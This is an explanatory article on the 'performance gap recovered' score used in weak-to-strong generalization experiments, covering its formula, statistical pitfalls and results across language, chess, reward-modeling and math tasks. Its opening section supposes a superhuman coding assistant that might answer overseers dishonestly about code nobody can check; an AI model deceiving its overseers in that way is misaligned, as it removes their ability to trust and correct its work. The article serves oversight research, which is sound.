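# Performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments as an indicator of scalable oversight

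## The supervision problem that the experiment imitates

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for experiments in which researchers train a capable AI model on the answers of a less capable one. It measures how much of its potential the stronger model reaches despite the weaker model's mistakes. At 0 the stronger model does no better than the weaker one, and at 1 it does as well as if every answer had been correct. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced both the experiment and the score. The weaker model is meant to stand in for people. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments, and if the systems become more capable than the people judging them, those judgments will contain errors that nobody can correct.

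### How people train language models

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "base model" as having a broad store of information and some grasp of context. The base model does not yet do what users ask, because it has learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective differs from following instructions helpfully and safely.

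Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, closes some of that distance. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues applied to OpenAI's GPT-3 with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to users' requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people will prefer. Finally, the reward model scored new outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce outputs that scored well. This step used about 31,000 requests and no new human labels.

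The reward model therefore extends a limited number of human judgments to many outputs that no person sees. This makes the method affordable, but it also passes on any errors in those judgments. If the contractors regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns to predict that preference, and the last step trains the language model to satisfy it.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests, so no person has to inspect each response. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these methods and found them well suited to mathematics and code but hard to extend to creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with several acceptable outcomes. For such work, developers still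 rely on reward models or on language models acting as judges, whose scores are only proxies for what people want. Human checking also gets more expensive as outputs grow longer. When tasks are near or above expert difficulty, human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

### Work that no one can check

Burns and colleagues illustrated the problem with the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted, whether it was safe to run, or whether the assistant was answering their questions about it honestly. A developer could still train a reward model on the reviewers' verdicts, but it is unclear how that model would treat code too complicated for the reviewers.

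Part of the example, which was hypothetical in 2023, has since become real. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product with no manually written code. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, put the product at over a million lines. That much code strains review, although volume alone does not put it beyond human understanding, and engineers steered this project throughout. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents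 wrote. These engineers are mostly short of time. The 2023 example describes a harder problem, because its reviewers would fail however much time they had.

The supervision problem is also hard to study. No broadly superhuman model existed in 2023 to experiment on. Even with such a model, researchers could not tell whether the training had worked if no one could tell whether its outputs were right.

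### A small model in the place of people

Burns and colleagues got around both obstacles by studying a smaller version of the problem. A small model, the weak supervisor, stands in for the human, and a large model, the strong student, stands in for the superhuman system. The researchers pick a task with known correct answers and have the weak supervisor label a set of examples. They train the student only on these labels, errors included, and then grade it against the correct answers, which they had withheld. They also train a second copy of the large model on correct labels to see what it can do at its best, and its score is the strong ceiling. PGR is the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the strong ceiling that the student closes.

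The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. A team can run the experiment with any pair of models on any task with an answer key, without recruiting participants, so results come quickly. However, the experiment relies on an analogy between a small model supervising a larger one and humans supervising a model more capable than they are. A small model's mistakes may differ in kind from human ones, and a large model pretrained on what people write about a task has already been exposed to human-level answers.

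It is not obvious that the student should ever be more accurate than its labels, since training adjusts it to agree with them, including the wrong ones. Suppose the weak supervisor marks exam answers as right or wrong and tends to pass long answers. A student that picks up this habit will match the labels better than a student that marks every answer correctly, so it will have a lower loss (the number that training reduces). EleutherAI, a research group that has run its own weak-to-strong experiments, concluded that beating the labels depends on the student not being too good at lowering its loss. According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with unlimited data, naive fine-tuning (training on the weak labels with the standard loss and no correction for errors) should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

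Weak supervision may still work because the student has already learned a lot in pretraining. A large model that can write complicated code has presumably also learned something about whether a given piece of code does what was asked. The weak labels then only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities is wanted. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had already described ordinary RLHF in similar terms. It explained that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could not teach much that was new.

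The essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), which shares the paper's title, compares a student model to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. The reader expects grammatical sentences and cannot predict where the next typo will fall, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught them. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student model outperforms its supervisor in this way. It might fail when the mistakes are consistent, because a reader whose textbook gives the same wrong formula in every chapter will learn the wrong formula. Human supervisors make both scattered and consistent mistakes, and a misconception they all share is a consistent one.

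### Better supervision and better generalization

In the wide sense, scalable oversight is the goal of keeping supervision reliable, by any method, as the supervised system becomes more capable than its supervisors. Burns and colleagues, like many others, use the term more narrowly, for methods that improve the supervisor's judgments. In a debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In critique, a model points out flaws in an output before a person rates it. Task decomposition breaks a job into parts small enough for people to check. These methods rely on some feature of the task, often that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If they succeed, the supervisor's labels become good enough for ordinary training.

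The other approach is to use the poor labels and try to get a model to generalize well from them by adjusting the training procedure. For instance, a developer might change the loss so that the student can keep a confident answer when a label contradicts it.

PGR was built to measure this second route. In the standard experiment the supervisor labels its examples alone, without debate or critique, and never interacts with the student. A PGR score is therefore no evidence of whether debate helps a human judge. Burns and colleagues noted that researchers could use the same set-up to compare both kinds of method. Ansh, a researcher who replied to the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, went further and argued that people should treat the two as one research direction and test each against the other. Ansh also gave a practical reason why the two had developed separately. A weak model has to follow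 instructions competently before it can judge a debate, while generalization is most interesting when the gap between supervisor and student is wide. The GPT-2-level supervisors in the OpenAI experiments were far too weak to judge a debate.

Weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight are easy to confuse, partly because they share a purpose. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) groups weak-to-strong generalization with amplification and reward-modeling methods, all of which aim to let weaker systems oversee stronger ones. Some newer work deliberately combines the two. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model writes critiques of a strong model's answers instead of labels, and writes new ones after each round of training. The strong model improved, but the improvement alone does not show whether it came from a more informative signal or from better generalization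 from a flawed one.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, expected developers to use both scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. One of his suggestions in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* was to collect human preferences with AI assistance, which improves the labels, and then train a reward model on those labels with the best available weak-to-strong technique.

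### From sandwiching to the 2023 experiment

The experiment descends from "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (Bowman et al., 2022) sets it out as a research method. Researchers choose a task at which a model is already better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and researchers judge the results by the experts' standard. As in the weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisors don't see the correct answers, but in sandwiching the supervisors are people.

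People are slow and expensive to experiment with, and in 2022 Bowman also raised the possibility of replacing the non-expert with a deliberately weakened language model. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their design was similar. They added a focus on generalization and could study much wider gaps, since sandwiching can only use the distance between a layperson and an expert. Leike credits Collin Burns with the idea and says he probably wouldn't have thought of it himself, though he quickly saw its promise once it was proposed. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced the work that December as the first paper from the company's Superalignment team, set up to work out how to align superhuman systems. OpenAI also released open-source code and launched a $10 million grant program for research on the problem.

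### The disagreement

The team planned to align one moderately superhuman model well enough to trust it with alignment research, then have that model work out how to align its successors. It did not expect weak supervision to keep working indefinitely as models became more capable. Leike estimated the gap to be bridged at roughly four orders of magnitude of effective pretraining compute above human level, which he called an educated guess with sizeable error bars. He expected naive fine-tuning to cover perhaps one of the four. He was also uneasy about relying on generalization for tasks that nobody can check, which he called a "leap of faith".

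It is disputed whether weak supervision will keep working as models become more capable than their supervisors. The hopeful argument is that a more capable model has a clearer internal picture of the task, so a rough indication from a weak supervisor should be enough, perhaps increasingly so. But a more capable model is also better at imitating its supervisor. The 2025 essay argues that with a wide enough gap the student must at some point learn the supervisor's errors, and that prior knowledge explains little once the desired performance exceeds anything in the pretraining data. Both arguments are consistent with good results across small gaps. They differ on what happens as the gap widens, which researchers can track using PGR.

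However, all the correct answers in these experiments come from tasks that people can already grade. Could researchers use a trend in PGR on such tasks to distinguish oversight that will keep working as models improve from oversight that will fail at superhuman levels, and could they write a forecasting question that captures the difference?

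## Running the experiment and calculating the score

Each PGR score comes from the test results of the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling. How researchers split the data, stop training and run the test can move the score by 10 percentage points or more, so a change in PGR over time means little unless the scores were produced the same way.

### Training the three models

Researchers start with a task that has an answer key and split its examples so that no model labels or is tested on examples it was trained on. For language tasks, Burns and colleagues divided each training set in half. They fine-tuned the weak supervisor on the first half, using the correct answers, and had it label the second half. It would have memorized many of the answers in the first half, so its labels there would have been more accurate than its labels on new examples. For the same reason,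 they kept related examples, such as those sharing a question, in the same half.

A weak label can be a probability or a single answer. On the language tasks, which the researchers had converted to yes-or-no questions, the supervisor might assign an answer an 80% probability of being correct. On chess puzzles, the label was the one move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability. The chess experiment used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for the test.

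The student trains on the examples the supervisor labeled, and the strong ceiling usually trains on the same ones, so only the labels differ. Researchers then test all three models on new examples, because the student might have memorized individual training labels. If it had, its score on the training examples would be a poor measure of how it handles the task in general.

According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), later work usually follows the same three training steps, but some teams vary them. For their mathematics experiments in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used small, already tuned chat models as supervisors instead of training their own.

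### Deciding when to stop

When the gap between supervisor and student is wide, the student's accuracy often rises early in training and then falls as the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers would like to stop near the peak, but they should find it using only information a weak supervisor could provide. EleutherAI therefore set aside a fourth group of examples, a validation set with weak labels, and kept the version of the student that did best on those labels.

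Stopping training where the student does best on the correct answers is cheating. The student still never trains on a correct label, but the experimenter uses correct labels to choose the best version of it, and people supervising a superhuman model would not have those labels. Burns and colleagues found that on language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over using weak labels to decide when to stop. On reward modeling, the gain was around 5 points. They warned that some of the apparent benefit may be noise, since picking the best of many noisy test results favors lucky ones.

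The answer key can also influence the result more gradually if researchers keep checking their methods against it and drop the ones that score badly. Burns and colleagues acknowledged making many such checks. As a safeguard, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### The formula and an example

With the three test scores in hand, the calculation is short:

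PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

The score is the part of the performance gap that the student closed, divided by the whole gap. A student that matches the supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* illustrates the score with an image-classification experiment. The weak supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labeled photographs from ImageNet. The students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The researchers left these models unchanged, trained only a simple classifier on top of each using 40,000 images, and tested on another 10,000.

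AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The smaller student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%. It closed 4.1 points of a 7.1-point gap, for a PGR of 57.8% (calculated from unrounded accuracies). The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. It closed 7.6 points of an 18.3-point gap, for a PGR of 41.5%.

The larger student is more accurate and improved more on its supervisor, but its PGR is lower because the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling was much wider. PGR can therefore fall even as students improve. The larger model is the better choice for someone who needs the most accurate classifier, but weak supervision left more of its ability unused. It fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, compared with 3.0 for the smaller model.

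### Scores below 0, above 1 and undefined

PGR can fall outside the range of 0 to 1. Guo and Yang (2024) ran the experiment with several pairs of open models in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, and some of their results fall outside this range. Some of Shi and colleagues' results do too.

| Supervisor and student | Task | Weak score | Student score | Ceiling score | PGR | Source |
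|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B | Ethical judgments | 79.0% | 67.2% | 84.2% | −2.25 | Guo and Yang |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Grade-school math | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | −2.43 | Guo and Yang |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 67B | Harder math (500 problems) | 11.4% | 21.2% | 19.6% | 1.20 | Shi and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Sentence completion | 89.4% | 86.6% | 89.1% | Undefined | Guo and Yang |

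A negative score means that the student did worse than its supervisor, but the size of the score is hard to interpret. The two negative scores in the table are similar, yet one student fell 11.8 points below its supervisor and the other only 2.4. The second student's loss was divided by a performance gap of just one point, which produced a large negative score. Negative scores are common when the supervisor labels data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 types of corrupted ImageNet images.

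A score above 1 is possible because the strong ceiling is itself a trained model, and a model trained differently can beat it. Shi and colleagues' student learned from a filtered set of weak answers, while the ceiling learned from the answer key. The supervisor may also have learned things that the student has not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that students gained more when the two models' predictions differed more. It concluded that the real ceiling is higher than earlier estimates, provided that training makes good use of what the supervisor has learned. In that case, there may be more to recover even at a PGR of 1.

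The formula divides by zero if the supervisor matches the ceiling, and gives a meaningless number if the supervisor beats it. In the last row of the table, the student lost 2.8 points relative to its supervisor, so dividing by the gap of −0.3 points would give a PGR of about +9. With Guo and Yang's filtering method, the student reached 90.0%, better than both other models, but would have scored −2. Guo and Yang rightly marked these cases as invalid. EleutherAI likewise excluded four of its 25 datasets, where all three models were nearly perfect. Researchers who exclude tasks should list them, because the average then describes only the tasks with a usable gap.

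### Why small gaps give noisy scores

A test includes only some of the questions researchers could have asked, so every measured accuracy has a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a model that gets 70% of 500 questions right, this is about 2 percentage points. Because PGR divides by the performance gap, an error that is small relative to an accuracy of 70% matters much more when the gap is only 8 points.

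If the errors in the three test scores are independent, the variance of PGR (the square of its standard error) is approximately

[student variance + (1 − PGR)² × weak variance + PGR² × ceiling variance] / gap²

When PGR is between 0 and 1, error in the student's score affects it most, because that error enters the calculation at full weight. With 500 test questions, accuracies near 70% and a PGR of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.31 for an 8-point gap. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes both no generalization and complete success. For a 20-point gap, the standard error is about 0.13. Matching that precision with the 8-point gap would take more than 3,000 questions.

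Shi and colleagues saw this effect when they tested the same DeepSeek models on 500 and then 5,000 mathematics problems. On the small test, the gap was 8.2 points, so a single problem changed the student's PGR by 2.4 percentage points. The student's accuracy was similar on both tests, at 21.2% and 19.96%, but its PGR fell from 119.51% to 98.52%. The best-scoring version of their method also changed. They concluded that the 500 problems were a reliable substitute for the full test. That is reasonable for accuracy, but the formula above gives a standard error of about 34 percentage points for the first PGR, so the small test could not show whether the student had passed its ceiling. One of their other students did pass its ceiling on the larger test, with a PGR of 110.95%.

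Even the ImageNet comparison is less certain than one might expect from 10,000 test images. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.08 for the smaller student and 0.03 for the larger one. Their PGRs differ by 0.16, which is only about twice the standard error of that difference, although the difference in accuracy is much clearer.

### Using the same test for all three models

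Assuming independent errors usually overstates the uncertainty, because the three models normally take the same test. If the test contains many hard questions, all three scores drop together, and much of this shared error cancels when researchers subtract one score from another. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason, and calls the gain in precision "free". If the three scores are equally noisy and the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the variance of PGR halves, and its standard error for the 8-point gap drops from 0.31 to 0.22.

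A paired bootstrap accounts for these correlations without a formula. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, then uses that draw to recalculate all three scores and the PGR. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the PGRs serves as a confidence interval. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) used this procedure, with 1,000 draws, to compare language models trained in different ways. Drawing separate questions for each model would lose the benefit of testing them all on the same questions. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated statistics, and the PGR, as a ratio of two differences, is one of these.

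When several questions concern the same passage, the researcher should draw whole passages, because related questions carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. If the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is close to zero, some draws will put the supervisor above the ceiling and produce absurd PGRs, which is a sign that the test cannot support a score. The bootstrap also leaves out the randomness of training, which researchers can measure only by training the models several times.

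### Choices that change the score

Two careful teams can get different PGRs from the same models, for example because they measure performance differently. Accuracy and error rate give the same PGR because they add up to 100%, but other measures can give a different one. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A student that ranks answers well but accepts too many of them loses accuracy but not AUC, so its PGR can be higher with AUC.

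*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) used excess risk, the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true values. Lower is better, so the paper reversed both subtractions in the formula. Squaring the errors also changes the PGR. Suppose a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model estimate people's ages with typical errors of 4, 3 and 2 years. The student has closed half the gap in years, but the squared errors are 16, 9 and 4, which gives a PGR of 0.58.

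The method of averaging can matter even more. With naive fine-tuning, Guo and Yang's pair of Llama 2 models had PGRs of 0.21, 0.39, −2.25 and 0.24 on four tasks. The median is 0.22, which suggests modest success, while the mean is −0.35. Averaging the accuracies across tasks before calculating PGR gives −0.28. Burns and colleagues reported the median across their language tasks, which keeps one narrow gap from dominating the result. But a median can hide a failure. Here it hides a student that lost almost 12 points of accuracy on ethical judgments. Publishing the three accuracies for each task would let readers check for such failures.

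Researchers also have to decide how to train the ceiling model. Dong and colleagues trained theirs on correct labels for both the supervisor's examples and the student's. The extra data should raise the ceiling and so lower PGR. If the student gets additional training, researchers have to decide whether the ceiling model should get it too. In their reward-modeling experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This step improves models trained on correct labels as well, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the ceiling model without this step, the score would have combined better use of weak labels with a general improvement in the model.

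The choice of ceiling is especially important when the test uses a different kind of data from the training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. Students trained with naive fine-tuning scored 6.37 points below a ceiling trained on correct labels from the test domain. Strong models trained on correct labels from the students' training domain also scored 5.22 points below that ceiling, so weak labels accounted for only the remaining 1.15 points. Using the test-domain ceiling to calculate PGR would have meant attributing the whole shortfall to weak supervision.

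PGR also leaves out what the large model could do before fine-tuning. Researchers can measure this with a zero-shot baseline, giving the model the task without any training examples. Suppose the supervisor has 60% accuracy, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is 0.6, but if the large model already scored 75% zero-shot, training on weak labels made it worse. Burns and colleagues found this in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model zero-shot. Their largest models also did about as well on many language tasks with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as with full fine-tuning. For models like these, a high PGR may be little evidence of what the training achieved.

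### The outperforming ratio

Another missing comparison concerns the correct labels that trained the supervisor. A developer who has those labels could give them directly to the strong model. Dong and colleagues call the resulting model the strong baseline, and they compare it with the student using the outperforming ratio (OPR):

OPR = excess risk of the strong baseline / excess risk of the student

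An OPR above 1 means the student is better than the strong baseline. If it is below 1, the developer would get a better result, and save computing power, by skipping the weak supervisor. PGR can't be used to check this because its formula omits the strong baseline. For example, if the excess risks are 12 for the supervisor, 4 for the student, 2 for the ceiling and 3 for the strong baseline, PGR is a respectable 0.8, but OPR is 0.75.

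Dong and colleagues produced this kind of disagreement in simulations where the supervisor relied on 200 features of the data and the student on 100. When they shared 10 features, the student beat both the supervisor and the strong baseline, given enough weak labels and a moderate number of correct ones. The student still beat its supervisor when they shared 90, but not the baseline. They attribute this to label noise, which the student inherits through the shared features, while the rest averages out as the number of weak labels grows. In the simplest version of their theory, where both models can represent the task almost perfectly, PGR with unlimited weak labels is at least 0.95 with 10 shared features and at least 0.55 with 90.

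More weak labels generally raised both PGR and OPR, with diminishing returns, in the simulations and in an experiment on estimating ages from about 24,000 photographs of faces. Training the supervisor on a larger number of correct labels could lower both ratios, even as the student improved, because the models it was compared with also improved. Two teams using the same pair of models on the same task could therefore report different PGRs only because one had more correct labels for its supervisor.

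## Results on language benchmarks, chess and reward modeling

OpenAI's 2023 study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, is still the baseline for PGR because it covered three quite different tasks and a wide range of model sizes. Its base models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, and the researchers paired many supervisors with many students to see how PGR changed as either model grew.

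With naive fine-tuning, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. How much of the gap they closed, and whether larger students closed more of it, depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with naive fine-tuning | As the student grows | As the supervisor grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks (median of 22 datasets) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
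| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; can exceed 40% across small gaps | Falls | Rises |
| Reward modeling | About 10% | Roughly flat | Almost never exceeds 20% |

A forecaster would expect weak supervision to work better as models improve if they looked only at the language results, and worse if they looked only at chess.

### Language benchmarks

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, reading comprehension and tweet sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into yes-or-no questions by pairing it with one possible answer at a time and asking the model whether that answer was correct. They balanced correct and incorrect answers so that guessing would score 50%. They trained the student models for at most two passes through the data.

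GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, according to the paper's summary. The median PGR was about 25% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. The rise in PGR with student size is the more surprising of the two trends, because a larger student has more capacity to learn its supervisor's mistakes. It is also the study's best evidence for the hopeful argument that a more capable model needs only a rough indication of the task.

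Results varied a lot around the median, though. On some datasets, accuracy eventually fell as models grew even when they were trained on correct labels, so part of the apparent failure of weak supervision may be due to peculiarities of those datasets.

### Chess puzzles

The chess puzzles came from the website Lichess. Each one consists of a position and the sequence of best moves that solves it. The model received the game so far as a list of moves and was scored only on whether it wrote the first move of the solution. It had no options to choose from, so guessing was of little use. The students made five passes through their training puzzles, without early stopping.

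These models already had some chess knowledge from their pretraining data, which included games between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club level. But those games record the moves people played, while solving a puzzle requires finding the best move.

With the weakest supervisors, students recovered almost none of the gap. PGR could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student grew. Unlike in the ImageNet experiment, a rising ceiling does not explain the whole drop, because the students' accuracy also flattened out and may have started to decline at the largest sizes. The zero-shot comparison showed that training on very weak labels even made some students lose skill they already had. Supervising through a chain of intermediate models reduced the problem, but that method is not naive fine-tuning.

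### Reward modeling

For the third task, the researchers used the private data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. Each example has a conversation that ends with a user's message, two possible replies, and a human labeler's choice between them. The model gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores determines the probability that one reply is better than the other. The student trained for a single pass on the supervisor's probabilities. Its test accuracy was the share of comparisons on which it agreed with the human labeler.

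Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and even a student slightly larger than its supervisor almost never recovered more than 20%. Suppose a supervisor agrees with human labelers 62% of the time and the ceiling model agrees with them 70% of the time. A student that recovered 10% of the gap would agree with them 62.8% of the time, a gain that would hardly justify training a larger model.

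The reward modeling result matters most for oversight because it comes from the task closest to real alignment training. Errors in a reward model affect the language model trained on its scores, while errors on a science quiz have no such further effect. Burns and colleagues did not train a language model this way, so the 10% describes the reward model's accuracy, not the behavior of an assistant trained with it. In 2023 they concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. The 2024 conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* changed "will likely" to "may".

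### Why reward modeling scored so low

The 2023 paper lists the contrast between the language and reward-modeling results as an open question. One possible explanation is that students learn too many of the supervisor's mistakes during training, but in the paper's experiments, stopping at the best moment gained only about 5 points, too little to explain much of the shortfall.

The conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests the other answer, that base models don't already represent which reply people would prefer. The extra training on the text of the conversations helped more. Combined with the best stopping point, it raised PGR to about 30% to 40%, competitive with the other two tasks. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra text may also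 have shown the student what good replies look like.

The training procedures also differed, since the language tasks used early stopping and reward modeling did not. Judging by the paper's comparison of stopping rules, early stopping based on the weak labels raised PGR on the language tasks by roughly 5 points, which is much less than the difference between 10% and 50%.

At least two other explanations are possible. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so even the labels treated as correct in this task are noisy, and a student model may have trouble distinguishing the supervisor's errors from ordinary disagreement. The pretraining data also probably included questions like those in the language benchmarks, and is less likely to have included anything like OpenAI's private comparisons. The study did not separate either effect from the difficulty of the task.

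### Language benchmarks with open models

Researchers have repeated OpenAI's language experiments with open models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them from OpenAI's list. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets with a measurable performance gap between the two models, but it varied a lot across datasets.

EleutherAI's usual procedure included OpenAI's confidence loss, which encourages the student to trust its own predictions, so this was not strictly naive fine-tuning. The confidence loss beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the difference was probably small. A more important limit is the small compute gap between student and supervisor. EleutherAI estimated that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size, which would give this student about 256 times the compute of its supervisor,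 whereas OpenAI's widest gap was about ten million times. The experiment also used only one pair of models, so it cannot show a trend.

Scores were lower in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which ran the naive baseline on three of the original datasets using OpenAI's published code. With GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, PGR was 46% on science questions, 21% on questions about everyday situations and 4% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, which was 12 to 19 percentage points more accurate than GPT-2 on these tasks, PGR was 45%, 21% and 18%. The students became more accurate, improving from 78% to 88% on the science questions, but PGR hardly changed on two of the three datasets. OpenAI's finding that PGR rises with the supervisor's size may therefore hold for the median of many datasets but not for each of them.

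### Mathematics and interactive tasks

In a mathematics experiment the student usually learns from whole written solutions, so it can pick up faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, had Gemma 2B supervise Llama 2 70B. On grade-school problems the supervisor scored 25.2% and the student 29.0%. On competition problems the supervisor scored 11.6% and the student 10.0%, a difference of 8 problems out of 500 that could be chance. They also tested Llama 3 models on OlympicArena, a much harder set of 313 problems, where the student solved two more than its supervisor.

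Yang and colleagues also tried putting four of the supervisor's solutions in Llama 2 70B's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on thousands of them. The model then solved 56.5% of the grade-school problems, nearly twice as many as after naive fine-tuning. It was evidently far more capable than its fine-tuned score indicated, and training on the full set of weak solutions had held it back.

The naive results of Shi and colleagues were higher but uneven. With Llama 3 models, PGR was 7% on grade-school problems and 36% on competition problems. With DeepSeek models, it was 51% and 66%. Their published accuracies imply that three of these four scores come from gaps of less than 10 points, which makes them unreliable. The fourth, DeepSeek's 51% on grade-school problems, comes from a gap of about 27 points and is close to OpenAI's typical result for GPT-4 on language tasks.

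*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own solutions and the supervisor's answers are used only to judge them. The models were tested on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Qwen3 1.7B, which solved 4.3% of the problems, supervised two larger Qwen3 models. The 4B student reached 19.6%, against a ceiling of 22.9%, and the 8B student reached 26.0%, against 27.4%, for PGRs of 0.82 and 0.94. The method may explain part of these results, because a student that writes its own solutions never has to copy a faulty one. But both students were also much better than their supervisor before any training, when their accuracies already corresponded to PGRs of 0.36 and 0.63.

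Weak supervision has also produced gains on multi-step tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students learned from records of a weaker model's attempts at interactive tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. The students consistently beat their supervisors and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. In one pairing, Llama 2 13B supervised Llama 3 8B, so the "strong" model was newer but smaller.

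### Question answering and chess with newer models

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested students of several sizes on chess and on five sets of multiple-choice questions, three of which OpenAI had used. They developed a way to filter out unreliable weak labels and compared it with a baseline of naive fine-tuning on a random selection of weak labels. Their main measure, "recovery", is easy to mistake for PGR, but it starts from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. It is the student's gain from training on weak labels as a share of its gain from training on correct labels. The PGRs below are calculated from their published accuracies.

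| Supervisor | Student | Questions: PGR before training | Questions: PGR after naive training | Chess: PGR after naive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 7B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| OLMo2 1B | OLMo2 13B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

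The question-answering scores are far higher than OpenAI's, but most of the difference comes from what the students could already do before training. OLMo2 13B answered 73.8% of the questions correctly with no training, 74.7% after training on weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was 0.83, but the weak labels added only 0.9 points, or 12% of the 7.4 points that correct labels added. As models improve, high PGRs on familiar benchmarks will become easier to get without the supervisor contributing much.

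Chess avoids this problem because every untrained model scored 0.0% under the test conditions. The chess experiment is also the closest newer counterpart to OpenAI's, with Lichess puzzles and 50,000 training examples for each student. It did not reproduce the downward trend. PGR for the Qwen3 students moved up and down without falling overall, and the two OLMo2 students scored almost the same.

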